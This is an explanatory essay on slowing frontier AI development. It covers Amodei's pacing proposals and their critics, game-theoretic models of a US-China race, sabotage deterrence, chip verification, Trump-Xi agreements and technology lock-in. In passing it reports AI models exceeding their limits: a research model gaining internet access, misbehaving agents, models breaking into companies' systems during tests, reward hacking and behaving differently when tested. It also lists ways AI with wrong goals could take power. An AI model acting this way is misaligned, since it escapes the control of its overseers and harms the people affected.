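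The plan lets democracies slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to the summary of Amodei's position in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If they slowed down more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks those projects would then run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid and, if they survived those risks, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

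Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains how a better model would lead to military domination. Like Kahl, he also objects that there is no single lead in AI. Applying the limit therefore requires choosing a measure of the lead. At half speed and with no dependence, CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead would allow 16 months of pacing. The estimate for Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index, at most 1.6 months, would allow about three months.

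The extra time Amodei hopes for is also hard to fit within his limit. He thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the danger. In 2023, though, he saw little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. To gain one extra year, the United States would have to develop AI at half speed for two years. It would lose 12 months of its lead if China kept its speed, or six if China half depended on American progress. An eight-month lead would cover only the second case. No current estimate of the lead is large enough to cover two extra years if China does not depend on American progress.

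This explains why Amodei called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation along with a slowdown. If American work supplied half of China's progress and the United States cut it off completely, China would slow to half speed. American companies could then slow to half speed too without losing their lead. But the November restrictions have only just begun, and earlier attempts failed to stop the leaks.

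At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into principles for a law in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He again rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

### Spending a lead

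Leopold Aschenbrenner had already argued in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the United States should build a large lead and, if necessary, give up part of it for safety work once AI was rapidly improving itself. He wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because rivals in a tight race would abandon caution.

Aschenbrenner would save the lead for later, while Amodei wants to start using it now. Waiting would give researchers better AI to help them and let them study the models that worried them most. But a lead can gradually disappear before anyone uses it. The government would also have to slow down just when, in Aschenbrenner's view, a few months could decide everything, and a government that believed this would find it very hard to give up even one.

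Parrack thinks the United States can pace its AI development without falling behind China because its real advantage is computing power, which he puts at nine times China's, a little above Epoch AI's estimate. If American laboratories used some of their lead to work on safety, they could still match China's research speed with a fraction of their chips. They could also use twice as much computing power for research as China does, which he thinks would let the lead grow, and put the rest into safety, security and running AI for customers. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for everything else.

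This is a good reason to think that falling slightly behind in models would not be fatal, but it depends on how each country divides its chips. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If four American companies split the US total equally, each would have only a little over twice as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's.

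Parrack also argues that a lead is of little use if a rival can steal it. American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign government, and pacing would give them time to improve their security. On this view, a country could slow its research for a few months and end up with a more secure lead.

Some of Amodei's critics think he asks for far too little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. With a lead of eight months, a complete pause would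 give negotiators 8 to 16 months before China caught up. If Lifland is right about the years required, the fifth premise is true of any slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and only an agreement with China would solve the problem.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. In August 2026, Axios reported, it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

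The two pauses total about 25 days, so they would have cut OpenAI's lead by less than a month even if OpenAI had stopped all its work and China had not slowed down. They also show that a large developer can stop an important part of its research and restart it within weeks.

OpenAI's pauses are poor evidence about a national slowdown, because its American competitors carried on and the first pause covered only some of its training. Estimates of the gap with China differ by several months, so no benchmark could detect a delay of 11 or 14 days. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have achieved in that time, or whether its researchers used the time for work they would have had to do later anyway.

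Parrack goes further and argues that a steadier company might avoid setbacks like OpenAI's and progress just as fast overall. He counts failed training runs and a cancelled release along with the forced pauses, and estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months in total. OpenAI has also had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. His conclusion is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing faster and slower laboratories. Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, had similar though less severe incidents.

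### Who agreed to slow down

AI companies were surprisingly receptive to slowing down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote a few days before Amodei's first essay that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." But President Trump then attacked the idea, and *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended it by 17 September.

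Trump called the premise of the proposal a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Qi reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who warned about a moratorium, also said AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, so Johnson's warning applies to Lifland's plan rather than Amodei's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to answer for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China. Amodei explicitly agrees with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead, and the limit he proposes is meant to prevent one.

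Other critics think even a limited slowdown would help China. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models on which everyone else builds. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. China's Qwen models had three billion downloads in six months. The worry about release rules is reasonable, but a government could slow research and still exempt less capable open models from those rules.

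Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not think the industry should police itself.

Chinese officials and experts saw Amodei's slowdown plan as an attempt to hold their country back. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while restricting its chips and openly trying to widen the American lead. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

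Xiang describes the plan accurately. Under Amodei's limit, the United States can slow down more if China is further behind, so the slowdown depends partly on holding China back. Li's explanation is weaker because Anthropic was doing well when Amodei wrote the essay.

Amodei's second step also faces a legal obstacle. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a good motive does not necessarily make such an agreement legal. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination would need government support. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. A law that set the same speed limit for every company would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing among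 themselves. In September, Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

Companies with legal permission would still need to agree on what to slow down. Leicht lists several possibilities, including limits on what models can do, on computing power for research, or on how much a company puts into new systems rather than existing ones. Each would shorten the lead by a different amount. A cap on research computing power would shorten it less than it seems if research speed rises as slowly with extra chips as Parrack estimates. By his figures, a laboratory that cut its research computing power by about 70 per cent would still work at roughly half speed.

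## Why both sides race, and whether both could slow together

The fourth premise of the no-slowdown argument is that the rival will not slow down. China would probably carry on if American companies slowed down alone, but it might slow down if Washington offered to do so jointly. Each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do and on how dangerous it thinks a race would be.

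### A game with two players

Suppose two countries each choose to race or to slow down. Winning is worth 1 to a country and losing is worth 0. If both make the same choice, they split the benefits evenly and get 0.5 each. A disaster, such as losing control of a very capable AI, is worth −4 to both of them, whichever country caused it. The chance of disaster is zero if both slow down, q1 if only one races and q2 if both race. On average, a country can expect:

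- 0.5 if both slow down
- 1 − 5q1 if it races alone
- −4q1 if it slows down alone
- 0.5 − 4.5q2 if both race

| Risk if one races / both race | Both slow down | Race alone | Slow down alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.20 | 0.05 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 12% / 15% | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.48 | −0.18 | Copy the rival |
| 15% / 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.85 | Slow down, whatever the rival does |

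When the risks are 5 and 10 per cent, both countries race and get 0.05 each, although they would each get 0.5 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The fourth premise is true here, and a promise to slow down is unreliable because each side gains by breaking it.

If the risk is 12 per cent when one country races and 15 per cent when both do, racing against a country that has slowed down is no longer worthwhile. Slowing down alone isn't worthwhile either, because most of the risk remains, so each country should slow down only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the other will. If the risks are 15 and 30 per cent, a country should slow down even if its rival races, since joining in would double the risk.

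Nobody knows which row is closest to the real contest. With these payoffs, racing alone stops being worthwhile once its risk reaches 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey did not measure how much of that risk would come from racing. A payoff of −4 is also mild for extinction. At −100, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 0.5 per cent.

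Leaders may instead think that losing is as bad as a disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. If losing is worth −4, a country should race against a racing rival even at risks of 15 and 30 per cent.

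The two governments may also disagree about the danger, and one government's optimism would be enough to start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid. For example, if Washington put the risks at 5 and 10 per cent and Beijing put them at 12 and 15, Washington would race and Beijing would follow.

### What the prize is worth

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma to set out the view it opposes. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. Only the order of these numbers matters. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND researchers Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, also applies the idea to AI. Rendall and colleagues cite it on whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage.

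That question matters because the dilemma depends on a large gap between winning and losing. Suppose followers catch up fairly quickly, so that winning is worth 0.7 and losing 0.3, while the risks stay at 5 and 10 per cent. A country then gets 0.47 by racing alone, which is less than the 0.5 from mutual restraint. If its rival races, it gets 0.09 by slowing down and 0.05 by racing. Slowing down is now the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that losing an AI race is much less frightening if the winner can't dominate everyone else and the loser may catch up.

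In the game, the two countries are also equals, although the United States is actually ahead. At risks of 12 and 15 per cent, racing alone is worth 0.40, so China would refuse a joint slowdown that left it with less than 40 per cent of the benefits. A deal that froze the American lead might fail for this reason, and Chinese commentators have objected to Amodei's plan on similar grounds. The United States would probably have to offer China something in return, such as chips or access to American models.

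### A close race makes developers less careful

Countries can choose how carefully to race as well as whether to race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

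A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe victory.

If two teams know each other's capabilities, the most care the leader can take is

care = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader took any more care, the follower would gain by cutting its own care and overtaking the leader. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes 0.3 units of care and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's care and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 per cent.

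The table shows the average chance of disaster when each of the two teams is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1.

| Enmity | Neither team knows any capabilities | Both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

The effect of enmity is easy to understand, but Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can also increase the danger. When two teams know they are almost level, a slight cut in safety precautions decides who wins, so both keep cutting. If neither knows the gap, the same cut probably won't change who wins. The danger also falls when skill matters more than risk-taking. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 4, the 67 per cent in the table would fall to 23 per cent.

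Public benchmarks give American and Chinese developers the kind of information that makes teams in the model careless, and the two sides are nearly level on some indexes. This result doesn't count against inspections, because the teams in the model learn about each other's capabilities but never about each other's precautions. A developer that could see its rival taking care would have less reason to cut its own precautions. The model also leaves out anything that happens after a team makes its choice, including punishment for carelessness.

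### How a race can defeat the country that starts it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence, that it would give its owner overwhelming military power, is also a reason not to race. A rival would have a strong motive to attack before the other country finished building it, and developers would have a strong motive to skip precautions. A government that won would also have enough power to threaten democracy at home. They conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust, as in the middle row of the first table, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

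Rendall and colleagues name three dangers: being overtaken, war and loss of control. The United States could start a race and lose it, perhaps because it provoked a more determined Chinese effort.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the racers' main assumptions for the sake of argument, including the claim that AGI would let its owner dominate the world. They then list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

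- AI with the wrong goals takes power from people.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to seize power.
- One country attacks another to stop it from building AGI.
- Rapid changes weaken society until its institutions collapse.
- People hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a good argument against one does little to rule out the others. If a race gave each danger an independent 3 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14 per cent, which is above the level at which racing alone stops being worthwhile in the game. The 3 per cent figure is only an illustration, but someone can think each danger unlikely and still have good reason not to race.

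### Less time for safety and weaker rules

Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for good results, but the reward is a stand-in for what they want. A capable system may find a way to earn the reward without doing the job properly. Two systems can also behave identically in training for different reasons and then behave differently in use. Frontier models can often distinguish tests from real use, which makes such differences harder to find.

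Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time to find such faults, move money and staff away from safety research, make companies more secretive, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. They also think that building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, which gives careless developers an advantage.

Having more developers also increases the chance that one of them will misjudge the risk, which Rendall and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few of the projects could have afforded a frontier model.

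A government can set the same rule for all companies in its country so that they don't undercut each other. No authority can do this for the United States and China, so each can point to the other to justify weaker rules. People also make this argument against rules that have little to do with safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against restrictions on training AI with copyrighted material.

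### How a race could lead to war

Countries have sometimes gone to war because they feared a rival was about to become much stronger. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that AI would lead to such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. The two leading countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that still looks harmless.

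The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to win through recursive self-improvement, because the rival's reason to attack would grow with the evidence that the plan was working.

Misjudgement could also lead to war. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they can't reliably measure military advantage from AI. Both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its command systems. AI could also leave leaders less time to decide. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders, and a country that thought it was falling behind might delegate even more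 of the decision to a machine.

Taiwan is the most likely place for such a crisis, since China claims the island and American AI depends on chips made there. Export controls may perversely weaken China's incentive to avoid a war, because the fewer of those chips China can buy, the less its AI developers would lose if fighting stopped production. The damage to the rest of its economy would still give Beijing a strong reason for caution.

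### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a way to discourage a race. Weeks earlier, Wang had paid for the newspaper advertisement telling Americans to win the "AI War." The paper argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain lasting dominance through AI, and that if every country expected this, none would try. It calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

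Sabotage could begin with spying and small, hidden changes that spoil a training run. If these failed, a country could openly hack a data centre or its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Under the proposal, governments would agree in advance on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes a strike on a data centre for the start of a larger war.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in the essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to superintelligence research, examined how the proposal would need to change to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Karl Mueller, who doubted that armies would adopt AGI quickly, wrote another response with two colleagues.

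One difficulty is deciding when to attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and an outsider can't easily tell an ordinary new model from a bid for dominance. A government could start a conflict over an ordinary model, or wait until it is too late to stop a rival from becoming dominant.

Sabotage might also do little damage. Even Colossus 2, SpaceX's giant data centre, holds only about a tenth of American computing power. The United States would replace that amount in about a month at recent rates of growth, and copies of the models would survive elsewhere. Sabotage would work better against a single secret project whose chips were all in one place. A country that feared sabotage would therefore spread out its chips, making them harder to inspect.

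The threat might still make leaders hesitate, because nobody can be sure how a rival would respond. But a plan that relies on attacking a nuclear power's most valuable computers is a poor first choice. It also requires much the same knowledge of the rival's projects as an agreement would.

### What the racers reply

Supporters of racing reasonably reply that even if everyone would be better off slowing down, no country can make that choice for its rival. In the first two rows of the game, racing is the right response to a rival that has already decided to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and add that a country's own behaviour affects what its opponent does.

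Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set out the racers' argument that moving faster would bring the benefits of AI sooner. AI that does what people want could cure diseases and make countries much richer. A delay would postpone these benefits, but a disaster could eliminate them permanently, so a one-year delay is worth accepting if it reduces the risk of disaster by enough.

A better argument against slowing down is that safety research needs capable models, both to study and to do some of the work, so a slowdown might delay progress on safety as well as the dangers. But this research doesn't require a race, because during a slowdown researchers could still study existing models and use them to automate safety work.

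Some of those racing think a lead protects them. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His argument is reasonable for hacking, where newer models help find and repair flaws, but it does not address the fear that an American laboratory could lose control of its own model.

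The racers' strongest fear is that a dictatorship might use superintelligence to rule forever. Rendall and colleagues call this reasonable but point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. They also doubt that the United States could reach superintelligence and then impose a safety system on China, as Aschenbrenner hoped, without China first going to war to prevent it.

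On balance, the case against racing is strong if AI could soon give one country lasting dominance, because the belief that it could makes accidents and attacks more likely. If AI is closer to an ordinary technology, racing is less dangerous, but the winner also gains less. Racing makes most sense between these two cases, when the winner would gain a great deal, the risk of disaster is only a few per cent, and the rival can do little to stop the leader.

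### What a joint slowdown would limit

An agreement would have to define what both countries were slowing down. The obvious candidates are easy to name but hard to enforce.

| Possible limit | What inspectors would check | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | How large data centres use their chips | Split the run between sites |
| Computing power for research | How a company divides its chips between research and customers | Disguise research as work for customers |
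| What a model can do | Results of tests before release | Use the model only inside the company |
| AI doing AI research | Records of how the company uses its own models | Falsify or delete the records |
| Total number of AI chips | Factory output and deliveries | Smuggle chips or hide old ones |

Limits on computing power are the most practical kind, but better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today will need about 3,700 in three years. The limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year to have the same effect. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers could eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so limits on chips can delay it but can't prevent it.

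A slowdown would reduce this problem if it also slowed algorithmic research, which is a reason to limit the computing power companies use for experiments as well as the size of the final training run.

Some proposals would go further and put the most advanced research under an international agency or a single shared project. They resemble the failed American plans for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War. Rendall and colleagues think countries might find it easier to share safety research, since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

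In the game, however, sharing safety research can leave both countries worse off. If it cuts the risks from 15 and 30 per cent to 5 and 10, racing becomes the best choice for both, and each country's payoff falls from 0.5 when both slow down to 0.05 when both race. Real governments are unlikely to calculate so neatly, but safety research could do harm if it makes a race look acceptable without making it safe. Sharing it works best alongside a limit on the speed of development.

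### How to check chips and data centres

Inspectors would need to know how many chips each country has, where they are and what they are doing.

Counting AI chips would be hardest in China. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the computing power smuggled there differ by more than the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 data center, so a Chinese declaration could be wrong by that much and outsiders couldn't prove it. New chips are easier to count because they come from a small number of factories. The count would become more reliable over time as older chips wear out and fall behind.

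Large data centres are hard to hide. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, 100,000 H100-equivalents would use about 210 megawatts, and satellites can see the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. A country could instead spread those chips over 20 sites of about 10 megawatts each, which would look like ordinary data centres. Training one model across all of them would be slower and need fast connections, but research consists largely of smaller experiments that could run at separate sites.

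Finding out what the chips are doing requires access to the machines. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested making chips occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would later show inspectors how it had trained its models, and the inspectors could rerun small parts of the training to check that this account matched the records. In principle, they could catch a forbidden training run without watching every chip all the time.

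Both countries would have reasons to refuse inspections and monitoring devices. Inspectors could learn trade secrets or help spies steal a model, and American companies already struggle to protect their models. China distrusts monitoring devices in American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20 chip, and Beijing would see a monitoring device in much the same way. The two sides would probably have to design the devices together and let each other take them apart.

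### When cheating pays

Inspections can deter cheating even if they miss some violations. In the first row of the game, a country that secretly races while its rival slows down gets 0.75, instead of the 0.5 it would get by slowing down too. If the rival discovers this in time and starts racing as well, the cheating country gets only 0.05. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 36 per cent.

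Random visits could do better than that at declared sites. Suppose a country has 100 data centres and breaks the rules at five of them. Inspectors who visit 20 sites at random have a 68 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five, though they would still have to recognise the violation. Visits to declared sites can't uncover secret ones, which is why an accurate count of chips matters.

Inspectors also have to discover cheating early enough. If both countries agree to work at half speed and China secretly works at full speed, it gains six months in a year. An American lead of eight months would survive that, so the United States could tolerate annual inspections. China has no lead to absorb the loss, and if the Americans cheated for a year, the eight-month gap would grow to 14 months. China therefore has reason to demand more frequent inspections than the United States needs, although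 American officials usually worry about Chinese data centres.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow its development. Before Trump's second term, they held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. At the White House, he called for safeguards on AI while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*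 (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from growing.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of their new dialogue, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called an "AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in a press release but would matter in a treaty, because a limit on superintelligence covers far fewer systems than a limit on AI.

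On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel would let each side warn the other about serious problems. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

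Such a channel could be useful even without a slowdown. In the summer, American models broke into real companies' systems during tests. If a model did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. The warning would help only if Beijing believed it, and a real attacker could send the same message as a cover, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on what evidence to send.

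When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The agreement goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and addresses one of the dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe. But neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Compliance would be very hard to verify, since an inspector can't tell from outside whether an officer has considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

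Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and the United States tightened its restrictions on chips for Chinese companies in the same week. The agreement is easier to reach than a joint slowdown, which would require both countries to give up progress towards better AI. Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on training or research for both to accept. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi will meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce.

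## How early choices can fix one kind of AI and who controls it

People who argue against slowing down fear permanently losing a lead. Their critics reply that the effects of rushing can be irreversible too. A country that rushes commits early to one way of building AI, to the few companies able to build it that way, and to the chips, contracts and laws those companies need. If a better approach appears five years later, switching may be too expensive. Economists call this lock-in.

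Nobody yet knows which kind of AI will prove safest or most useful, so early choices are partly guesses. Each choice attracts money, skills and customers to the chosen technology, which makes the next choice more likely to favor it too. Its suppliers gain power over everyone who depends on it and can use that power to protect their position. A slower start would leave more time to find mistakes while they are still easy to fix.

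### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriters jammed when someone typed too fast. Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys and improving the machine, and in 1873 the gunmaker Remington took over production.

By 1880 there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and inventors were already finding ways to keep typewriters from jamming. Some rival typewriters had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, their makers began to offer QWERTY as well.

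David attributes this mainly to the spread of touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each new machine made the skill more worth learning. Typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists. QWERTY's early lead was very small, but David thinks buyers' expectations may have magnified it.

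### Arthur's model

The economist Brian Arthur worked out the mathematics of such contests, first in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). Suppose users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A by 10 units and half prefer B by 10. Every user also gains 0.5 units for each adopter by which a technology leads, because a popular technology attracts improvements and trained people. For a user who prefers B,

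advantage of choosing A = 0.5 × A's lead − 10

This becomes positive once A's lead passes 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20. From then on, every new user chooses A, and B never catches up.

Until one technology is more than 20 users ahead, each new user is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. One technology will eventually get that far ahead, after about 440 users on average, but nobody can know in advance which one. If a government buys ten copies of A at the start, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 74 per cent.

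The winner may be the worse technology. Suppose B would become 50 units better for everyone after its 500th user, through improvements that come only from experience. Every later user would then be at least 40 units better off with B. But users in the model consider only what each technology offers today, so if A pulls ahead first, B never gets its 500 users.

The formula also gives the subsidy needed to change course. To win back a user who prefers B, a government would have to pay just over 5 units when A leads by 30 and just over 490 when A leads by 1,000, so a subsidy that would have worked early on would be too small later.

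Lock-in happens only if the benefits of popularity are large enough. If those benefits never exceeded 8 units, users who prefer B by 10 would not switch, and the two technologies would share the market.

### Can foresight prevent lock-in?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with a technology that people know to be worse. Many early choices persist without doing harm. People later regret others that were sensible given what anyone knew at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a market failure only if people could have known about a better option and had a practical way to adopt it, and they think this is very hard to establish.

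Liebowitz and Margolis's main reply to Arthur is that somebody usually owns the better technology and can profit from promoting it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first user gets 10 units from technology A and only 4 from technology B. Arthur's users all choose A, although B becomes better after 30 adoptions. But Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 expected users, B's owner could afford to spend up to 2,090 units attracting early ones, while A's owner could afford only 1,450.

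Their real-world example is the video recorder. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975, two years before RCA brought the rival VHS format to American shops, and for most of that time it had the American market almost to itself. VHS outsold Betamax within months because its larger cassette could record for longer. They had also disputed the QWERTY story in an earlier paper. But Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, tested several of the disputed points with probability theory and computer searches, and strongly supported David's account.

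According to the abstract of Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), rational expectations can make lock-in worse, since people who expect a technology to win have another reason to choose it.

Liebowitz and Margolis's objection applies well to AI products, because developers have rich investors and can sell at a loss to win users. It applies less well to safety. If another method of building AI were easier to understand and control, much of the benefit would go to people who never bought it. The method's owner couldn't charge them, and so might not have enough money to attract early users.

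A government that knows it might choose wrongly can also decide when to commit. Suppose committing a year early is worth 10 units, but there is an even chance of picking the wrong technology. A mistake costs 40 units, or the cost of switching if that is lower. If switching costs 5 units, the expected loss is 2.5 and committing early is worthwhile. If switching costs 40 or more, the expected loss is 20 and waiting is better, provided the extra year reveals the right choice. The case against haste therefore depends heavily on the cost of switching.

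### Chips that suit one idea

Almost all frontier models are large neural networks, and developers have improved them mainly by using more computing power. Hooker (2020) warns in *The Hardware Lottery* that this success may be partly luck. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the main method for training them, by 1963, but ordinary processors were bad at the huge matrix multiplications involved. Most specialised AI machines of the 1980s, and the most popular programming languages in the field, were better suited to logic-based AI. Neural networks took off only after researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores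 to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, researchers managed the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

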